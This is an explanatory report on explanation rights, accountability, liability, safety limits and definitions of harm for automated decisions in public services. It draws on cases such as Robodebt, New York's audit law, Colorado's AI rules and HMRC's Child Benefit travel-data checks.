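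Participants in both studies had no prior knowledge of the cases they were shown. An experienced caseworker may know that a client has just recovered from an illness, and could use an explanation to see that the software has missed it. This benefit is plausible, and the office can test for it. It could randomly assign half its caseworkers to see explanations, include some recommendations that an expert panel has judged to be wrong, and count how many of these each group overrules. It should also count the good recommendations each group overrules, since a caseworker who rejects everything will catch every mistake. Asking caseworkers whether they like the explanations would not show whether the explanations help them catch mistakes.

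### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to some explanations. Anyone subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects, can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the apparent exemption for decisions that a human signs off. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. A jobseeker whose caseworker almost always follows a score could make a similar argument, but the situation differs because SCHUFA supplied its scores to outside firms, while the employment office would be using its own software.

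In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU described what a good explanation contains. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

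A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The eight-month letter would probably meet most of this standard, even though it doesn't help the jobseeker find work. The court was interpreting a right to understand and challenge a decision, which doesn't include a right to an estimate of what the course would have done for him.

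Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even when a caseworker exercises their own judgement. It excludes some uses, such as critical infrastructure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that the court's standard should guide Article 86 too,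 and that organisations should explain decisions without waiting for a request. An academic commentary from AlgoSoc predicts that the new right will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk rules, kept that general date except for provisions with their own dates, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. The amended text on EUR-Lex postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in one of the postponed sections. An office could argue that its software is not legally high-risk until those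 rules apply in December 2027. A jobseeker could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

The exemption for systems already in service may cause a longer delay. Read literally, it also covers Article 86, so if the employment office uses software from 2027 to turn someone down, that person might have no right to an explanation under the Act until August 2030. The right under the GDPR has no such exemption, and it also covers rules written by people that fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

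The GDPR itself may change. In a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed turning the ban on fully automated decisions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let organisations refuse or charge for more requests for access, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). An early compromise among the member states seems to have dropped the change to automated decisions, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, and the two sides can begin negotiating only then, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The current GDPR applies until those negotiations finish.

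A drafter who doesn't want to depend on these dates can put the duty in the contract. For every refusal, the supplier should provide the facts the software used, the rule or main reasons it applied, and, if there is one, a change the person could make that would have reversed the answer. The office should be able to check the change by entering it and running the software again.

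## Assigning responsibility: records, audits, appeals and liability

An explanation is of limited use to a jobseeker if nobody has to answer for the decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A requirement for accountability therefore has five elements to specify, and a single decision at the employment office involves several such relationships.

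| Who answers | To whom | For what | By what standard | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Office | Software that applies the agreed rule and keeps logs | The contract | Loss of payment or of the contract |
| Caseworker | Manager | Reading the client's file before following a recommendation | The office's written procedure | Retraining or discipline |
| Director of the office | Ministry and public auditor | The choice of decision rule and its results | Targets set before launch, such as the number of people in work after six months | An order to change or stop the rule |
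| Office | Jobseeker | Correct facts, reasons and a fair review | The published rule | A new decision, and compensation for any loss |

If the table listed only the caseworker, the person with the least control would take all the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the impact when an automated system fails.

For harm, the standard is the hardest part to specify. The director can report that 425 of the 1,000 jobseekers are in work, but not how many people the course kept out of a job.

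### Seven steps and how they fail

The procedure starts by naming an owner who has the power to switch the software off. It fails at once if two departments share the software and each assumes the other has checked whether it is legal.

Before launch, the owner writes an impact assessment setting out whom the system could hurt, what else the office could do with the money, and what finding would make the office cancel the plan. At the employment office, the assessment should cover the lock-in effect. If the office has already signed the contract, or no finding could stop the launch, the assessment is only a formality.

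Once the software is running, it needs to log the version in use, the facts about each client, the recommendation and the caseworker's decision. A log of final decisions alone would not show how often caseworkers follow the software. Under the draft European logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the logs must let people check whether a system worked like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify that harm. Such logs work well for finding faults. But Mara's log would show the software working as intended, and nobody could learn from it how she would have done with counselling, however long the office kept it.

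The next step is an independent audit. The auditor needs the raw data, a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and a definition of failure. The reviewer of Meta's housing ads, whom Meta proposed and pays, lacks much of this.

The office then has to notify the people affected. A notice can fail if it is posted on a web page that no jobseeker visits, or sent only to people who were refused. Mara was offered a place, so she might never hear that software had recommended her.

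Human review requires someone with the authority to overturn a decision, the time to examine it, and evidence other than the algorithm's score. If reviewers overturn 1% of decisions, either the decisions are good or the reviewers are approving them without checking. The office can find out which by adding cases with known mistakes to the files they review and seeing how many they catch.

The last step is compensation, which should put people where they would have been without the mistake. If the office had the wrong date on file, it can offer the person the next free place. Compensation fails if people have to prove their case with records that only the office holds.

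### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at nearly all of these steps, although its central rule was simple arithmetic. Australian unemployment benefit depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's income data covered longer periods, often a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the government's software compared the two. If people did not explain a mismatch, which was often years old, the software spread their income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

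Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The tax record shows A$26,000. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so this person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year rarely earn a steady income.

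Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. The automated scheme started up to 20,000 reviews a week and left recipients to disprove the debts. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000 people.

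In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The government continued the scheme without appealing. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's communication in April 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful.

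The government did not concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. It later refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in the class action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Individual officials took much longer to answer for the scheme. Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme was designed, apologised in June 2020 for the hurt and hardship it had caused. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people for further investigation. In 2024,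 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the referrals, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

A requirement for a readable model would not have stopped Robodebt, because anyone can understand "your yearly income divided by 26". A clear explanation would have helped people who still had their old payslips, but the letters did not provide one. The scheme lacked anyone with both the power to stop it and a duty to act on the legal advice. Carney's rulings could have served as a warning if the department had been required to treat a successful appeal as evidence about every similar case.

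Robodebt's false debts were also much easier to measure than Mara's loss. Payslips show what a person really owed, so the government could work out whom it had wronged and by how much.

### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require independent audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to choose candidates for jobs or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 once it has published the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

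For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still be complying with the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or has one and ignores the law.

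The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two complaints in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

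Relying on complaints works badly here because candidates rarely know that software has screened them, and employers fail to provide the notice that should tell them. Employers also have little incentive to comply. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day can count as a separate violation, but employers are fined only if the city notices, whereas publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. A better law would require every large employer to file a statement, even if it says it has no such tool, so that inspectors could check a random sample.

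### The American rules that start in 2027

Two American states start applying broader rules on 1 January 2027. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the law required risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. After industry opposition, the legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

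The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains none of those three duties and doesn't require an independent audit. It keeps the steps that come after a decision, which are records, notice and review. California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules, and most of the table below draws on that comparison and the text of Colorado's law.

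| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone doing business in the state, whatever their size, including non-profits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data |
| Software covered | Output that "materially influences" a decision | Software that decides without human involvement |
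| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, housing, finance, health care, insurance, essential public services and benefits | The first five of these |
| Notice beforehand | A prominent public notice is enough | A notice when or before the business collects the data, explaining how the system works and how to opt out |
| Information afterwards | A plain description within 30 days of an adverse decision | On request, how the system used the person's data and how the business used the output |
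| Human review | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | An opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | The attorney general alone, usually after 60 days to fix the problem | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

California's definition lets businesses avoid the rules by using a reviewer who understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is sensible if reviewers do all that, but the same problem arises as in New York, because the business makes the first judgement about whether it is covered. California also waives the opt-out and appeal duty for software that only assesses a person's ability for hiring or admission, if the software works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

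Colorado's scope is wider but has large exceptions. Most health-care organisations are covered only for employment decisions, and insurers that already follow the state's insurance rules count as complying. California's rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public employment office. Colorado's list includes public benefits, but the duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is debatable whether a public office qualifies.

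Colorado's law would do little for Mara even if it covered the office. It gives people a right to an explanation and to human review only after an adverse outcome, meaning a decision that denies, reduces or worsens access to something. The office gave Mara a place on the course, so its decision would not count as adverse. Someone who was refused a place could request a review, even if counselling was better for them than the course would have been.

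Colorado's law helps divide responsibility. Companies must keep records for at least three years. In discrimination cases under existing state law, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer (the organisation using the software) according to what each did. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended or agreed. With a narrow exception for developers, neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

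### Disputes over Colorado's rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Much of the dispute is about when software "materially influences" a decision. According to Byte Back (2026), the first draft offered two tests, and the second test made it easier for a company to argue that its software falls outside the law. The interim draft of 6 October uses the second test, which presumes influence if a decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

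The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects even to this version. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, and we can't tell whether a score influenced a caseworker unless we know what the caseworker would have decided without it. But the company is in the best position to find out. It can have caseworkers record their own decisions on a random sample of files before they see the score, which would be better evidence than a general claim of independence.

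Crenshaw also asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, and objects to naming every source of personal data, which may be impossible to trace through several vendors. Both are reasonable concerns, especially for small companies. The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude software that applies fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cutoffs, because it has no discretion of its own. This request is riskier because Robodebt had no discretion either, and the exclusion could exempt a similar scheme.

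By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other civil-society groups commented that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's Kara Williams told the hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The phrase "commercially reasonable" gives this concern some support, since a company could refuse a human review because it costs too much.

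A lawsuit may matter more than either set of objections. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the original law, and the US government joined the suit on xAI's side. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government argued that a duty to prevent disparities pushes companies to adjust their systems by race and other characteristics. The new law has no such duty, so xAI may have to change its complaint.

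The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from enforcing the old law or any replacement passed in the same session. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and its wording isn't limited to xAI. The company has until 28 days after the final rules are adopted to make that request, and the docket showed none by mid-November. Since only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, companies will have to comply from 1 January but may face no penalty for early violations, even after the case ends.

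Jena Griswold, who won November's election for attorney general, will enforce the law, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement it for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. With that budget, Colorado will probably depend on complaints as much as New York did.

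### What a person has to prove to get compensation

Colorado's law gives individuals no new right to sue. If they can sue under another law, they generally have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused them a kind of damage the law recognises. Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, asking whether the loss would have happened without that conduct. In Mara's case, this means asking whether she would have found a job with counselling, which nobody can observe.

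Suppose a court somehow knew that the mix with harm was the true one for Mara's cell. Each of the 75 people out of work after the course would then have a two in three chance of having been harmed by it. If the court required proof that harm was more likely than not, as common-law courts generally do in civil cases, all 75 could win full compensation, including 25 whom the course had not harmed. If the course had harmed only 30 of the 75, each person's chance would be 40%, and all of them would lose.

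A fairer method is to compensate people for a lost chance, which French courts do in some cases. Each of the 75 would then get two thirds of the value of a job, and the payments would add up to the total loss of the 50 people the course harmed. But the court would still need to know the share of people harmed, and the office's records are equally consistent with the course harming no one. Mara would also have to show that the office did something wrong, and offering a course that helps people on average is not obviously negligent.

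The EU has made some liability claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

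Courts can order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if a manufacturer refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, so good logs can protect a careful supplier as well as an injured person.

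The directive recognises only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work

Under the directive, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own. Six months without a wage is a purely financial loss, so Mara could not claim for it. If unemployment led to diagnosed depression, she could point to a recognised kind of damage, but she would still have to link it to a defect in software that worked as its designers intended.

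Other European routes to compensation are also narrow. The GDPR covers financial and emotional damage, but only if someone broke its rules on personal data. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault and causation easier to prove in national courts, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A contract or a public compensation scheme can avoid the problem of proof by paying for failures that the office can check. For example, someone who was refused a place because of a wrong date could get the next free place and a fixed sum for each month of delay. For losses like Mara's, the office could offer extra job-search help to everyone who is out of work after the course, whatever the cause. Some of the help would go to people the course never harmed, but the office would not have to work out who was harmed.

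## Setting a safety limit and watching for failures

A safety requirement should make losses rare or small, rather than just compensate people afterwards. Engineers can call something safe even if it sometimes hurts people. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". As in the EU's draft standard, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A tolerable (or acceptable) risk is one that society accepts in a given context.

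Suppose a fault in the employment office's software sends 1% of files to the wrong team, and each person affected waits an extra month for help. Among 1,000 jobseekers, that delays about ten people. If the office accepts up to 20 lost months per 1,000 jobseekers, its software is safe in the engineering sense, although those ten are worse off. To be harmless, the software would have to spare all ten, because harmlessness concerns each person and not just the total that the safety limit covers.

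The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Ten people who lose one month each then count the same as one person who loses ten months. An office that thinks the ten-month loss is worse needs a separate limit on long delays.

According to the ISO/IEC guide, the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so drafters should name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". In a contract, "at most 20 months of work lost per 1,000 jobseekers a year" is clearer than "the software shall be safe". The guide's definition of harm leaves out lost work, so the contract has to name it as a harm.

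### From hazards to limits

The office starts by listing hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. The list should include misuse that the supplier can foresee, such as a caseworker accepting every recommendation without opening the file. For each hazard, the office sets a limit and decides in advance what it will do if the limit is exceeded. The limits in this table are invented.

| Hazard | Limit | Response |
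|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates on file | 1% of a monthly sample | Check every file before refusing anyone a place |
| Caseworkers approve bad recommendations | They miss 20% of planted mistakes | Give them fewer cases and retrain them |
| The course delays people's job search | Two months in, employment is 5 points lower than with counselling | Shorten the course or release people for interviews |
| The labour market changes | The data rule out the gain the office expected | Pause new places for the affected cell |

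ISO/IEC rank the possible responses, with design changes first, guards second and information for users third, because guards can fail and people may ignore information. For lock-in, a shorter course is therefore better than a leaflet telling participants to keep applying for jobs.

The AI Act requires a similar process. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand, and reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If the software could steer people with good job prospects towards counselling, a provider's argument that lock-in is a problem with the course and not the software would be weak.

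A test on last year's records shows only how the software would have done last year. The office should also test the software on records from a recession, records from another region, and files with missing dates.

### Letting the software abstain

Software can leave some cases undecided. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds several decision rules that do about equally well on past data, and abstains where they disagree. The office can then hand those cases to a caseworker or apply its present rule.

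Abstaining also gives some protection against outdated data. Suppose outcomes may have shifted by up to 15 points since the office collected its records, and that abstaining means tossing a coin between the course and counselling. The toss halves the possible loss, because only half of the people get whichever option has become worse. A result by Sawarni and colleagues implies that the rule with the best worst case recommends the course only where its estimated gain is above 15 points. In the training example, that rule would recommend the course to both long-term cells, where the gains are 30 and 20 points, and abstain for both recent cells, where the gain is 10.

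Handing a case to a caseworker is useful only if the caseworker has time for it and has knowledge that the software lacks. The office should count abstentions by group. If the office has fewer records on group B, the software will probably abstain more often for B, and B will benefit less from any improvement.

### Replacing a rule without doing worse on average

Safe policy learning is a set of methods for replacing a decision rule with one that is at least as good on average, with a stated confidence. *V* is the average outcome under a rule, such as the share of people in work. The requirement, adapted from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is:

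*P(V(new rule) ≥ V(present rule) − ζ) ≥ c*

Here *c* is the required confidence, often 95%, and *ζ* is the loss the office will tolerate. A drafter should check *ζ*, because if it is 2 percentage points, a new rule could put 20 fewer people per 1,000 in work and still pass.

Sawarni and colleagues learn a new rule on one part of the data, use the present rule wherever the new one abstains, and test the combination on the rest of the data. They adopt it only if the lower confidence bound on the average gain is above zero. Suppose the test shows a gain of 4 points with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 2 points. The lower bound is 4 − 1.64 × 2 = 0.7, so the office adopts the new rule. If it had tested five candidate rules, it would need a stricter multiplier of 2.33, because one of the five might do well by luck. The lower bound would then be −0.7, and the office would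 keep the present rule. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method adopted a worse rule at most 5% of the time.

Often the data don't cover the cases that matter. An office that has only given the course to people out of work for a year has no record of how anyone else does on it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, handle this by assuming the worst outcome compatible with the data and some stated assumptions. They change the rule only where doing so would be an improvement even in that worst case.

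For example, a hypothetical neighbouring office finds that 52% of people who start the course after 12 months out of work have a job six months later. It assumes that this share changes by at most 1 percentage point with each additional month of unemployment.

- After 9 months out of work, at least 49% would find work with the course. If 44% do so with counselling, the office can safely offer them the course.
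- After 4 months, the course guarantees only 44%. If 50% find work with counselling, the office keeps its present rule.

Without the assumption, the share who find work with the course could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the office could never extend the course. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption, which the office can't confirm from its data because nobody has taken the course after 4 months.

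Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 criminal cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm advises a judge on whether to release defendants before trial. When they gave new violent crimes a low enough weight, they could safely flag fewer people as likely to commit one. When the weight was high, the method kept the existing rule for flagging people. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the overall recommendation on release. This caution is reassuring if the existing rule is good, but it also makes a bad rule harder to replace.

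A cruder safeguard is to count records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) keeps the old rule wherever uncertainty is high. In the version that *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes, a new rule may depart from the old one only in situations where the data contain enough examples of the new decision. If the old rule never sends members of a small group on the course, those examples will never accumulate unless the office sends some members anyway, for instance by lottery.

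All these guarantees are about averages. Jin and Egami point out that "safety" in this research often means doing no worse than the status quo, whereas their own method limits how many individuals a decision harms. Suppose the office now gives its 250 places to B-long-term and considers giving them to A-long-term instead. The number of people in work would rise from 400 to 425, so with enough data the new rule would pass. But B would lose 50 jobs, so at least 50 people would be worse off.

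The office could require the new rule to pass in each group separately, which would block this change. That requirement would not help with Mara's cell, A-recent. Sending everyone there on the course raises employment by 10 points, whether nobody misses out on a job because of it or 50 people do.

### Noticing that the course has stopped working

Suppose employers start hiring faster, so people lose more by spending weeks in class. In A-recent, only 55% now find work with the course, against 60% without it. The office doesn't know this yet. It has been drawing lots in that cell and has results for 250 people in each arm, which happen to match the true percentages. The estimated effect is −5 points, and its standard error is:

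*√(0.55 × 0.45/250 + 0.60 × 0.40/250) ≈ 0.044*

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −14 to +4 points. Because the interval includes zero, an office that waits for proof of damage will continue the course.

The confidence interval around an estimate of −5 excludes zero only with about 750 or more people in each arm. Even with 750, the office would detect a true effect of −5 only about half the time, because estimates vary by chance. The chance of detecting it is about one in five with 250 people per arm and 80% with about 1,530. A-recent has 250 jobseekers, so reaching 750 per arm would take six intakes of that size. By then, the course would have reduced the number of people who found jobs by about 38.

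The office can do much better by testing whether the course still produces the gain of +10 that justified offering it to this cell. The interval from −14 to +4 excludes that gain, so the data show that the course no longer works as well as it did, although they can't show that it does harm. With 250 people per arm, the office has about a 92% chance of detecting this decline. A drafter can require a pause and a review at that point, so that the office has to show again that the course works. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, about one in every 40 checks of a course that hasn't changed.

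This monitoring depends on keeping some people in counselling. If everyone took the course and employment among participants fell from 70% to 55%, the office couldn't tell whether the course had become worse or jobs had become scarce.

The plan also has to cover what people get after a pause, since an office that stops offering a course has made another decision about its jobseekers. Cancelling the course everywhere because of A-recent would take away gains of 30 points in A-long-term and 20 in B-long-term, so the office should pause it only in the affected cell. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

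### Child Benefit and the missing safety limit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. It began matching its records with flight data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the scheme got worse as it grew.

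In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a UK job, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants while it investigated, and found 61% of them ineligible. When it expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff, and dropped the initial payroll check because it thought this was too complicated for them. The flight data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. The pilot had therefore tested a different system from the one HMRC launched.

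HMRC already knew that the flight data recorded trips people had booked and then cancelled. Other errors emerged only later. For example, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic could appear never to have come home. The payroll check had been the main guard against such errors, and HMRC removed it without formally assessing the risk or deciding how much risk to accept.

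HMRC tracked fraud and savings but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. It realised around mid-October that something was wrong, yet opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, its highest weekly total. It stopped at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants. If it had decided beforehand to pause once weekly calls from claimants exceeded 12% of open enquiries, it would have paused after the week of 29 September, before opening over 14,000 more. The 12% figure is easy to pick in hindsight, but any limit would have made HMRC consider stopping earlier.

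By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). The ineligible group may still include some eligible people, because HMRC ended payments to claimants who didn't reply, and the group shrank from 9,600 to 9,300 as people asked for their cases to be reconsidered.

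Early results were misleading because HMRC generally closed eligible cases sooner. In November and December 2025, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by February the share was 41%. The same problem affects the figures since the scheme restarted in March 2026. Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed since then were ineligible, but HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100. To avoid this bias, an office should calculate the rate for a given month only after closing nearly all the cases from that month.

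The National Audit Office found that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the first rollout were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Part of this drop may be because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which made the check easier to pass. The scheme still saved an estimated £60 million, so it could meet a requirement based only on total savings even though payments had stopped for 14,400 eligible claimants.

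When HMRC doubted a family's eligibility, it suspended payments before asking questions, so eligible families had to manage without the money until HMRC backdated their payments. Since March 2026, it has again run the initial payroll check and given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Some ineligible people will therefore be paid for longer, at a cost of about £108 for every four weeks of benefit for one child.

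## Defining harm: worse off than what?

HMRC eventually backdated the payments it had suspended, so an eligible family ended up with the same total as if the payments had never stopped. By that measure the scheme harmed none of these families, but it may have harmed thousands if the measure is how much money they had for food while they waited. The drafter of a no-harm requirement must decide in advance which outcome counts, for whom, compared with what, and whether to limit the number of people harmed or the size of their losses.

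### Which outcome, and whose

In the training example, the office counts only whether people are in work after six months. Suppose it also counts the time the course takes. In the mix without harm, the course does not affect whether 225 of the 250 people in Mara's cell have a job, but it takes several weeks of their time, so it now leaves 90% of the cell slightly worse off. Leaving time out is defensible if people can turn the course down, but the drafter should make that choice openly.

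The person affected may also value outcomes differently from the office. Someone caring for a sick parent might welcome a delay before starting work. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, usually judge harm by the affected person's values but allow exceptions. For example, we might prefer the parent's view to the child's when deciding whether refusing the child ice cream is harmful. The requirement should also state whether it covers people who never took the course, such as a jobseeker who loses a vacancy to one of its graduates.

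### The philosophers' definition and its hard cases

The leading philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) lists five serious objections to this account, two of which matter especially to someone drafting requirements.

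One objection is that the account makes it hard to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. In *Harm*, Hanna (2016) defends the account against a case from Ben Bradley. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour.

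However, some omissions do seem harmful. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, change the story so that Bob has already paid for the clubs and a shop clerk refuses to hand them over. Beckers and colleagues compare diners who leave no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with diners in European countries where nobody expects one. In each pair, the person goes without the same thing but could reasonably expect it in only one case. Refusing someone a place on the course is therefore more like the clerk's refusal if the law entitles them to the place, and more like Batman's if it doesn't.

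The other objection is about preemption, where one cause produces a result that another cause would otherwise have produced. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Preemption could easily happen to a benefit claimant. Suppose one agency's software wrongly cancels a woman's claim on Monday, and a second agency's software would have cancelled it on Tuesday. The first agency can say that she would have lost the money anyway, and the second that it did nothing. On the simple account, neither agency has harmed her, even though she has lost her income.

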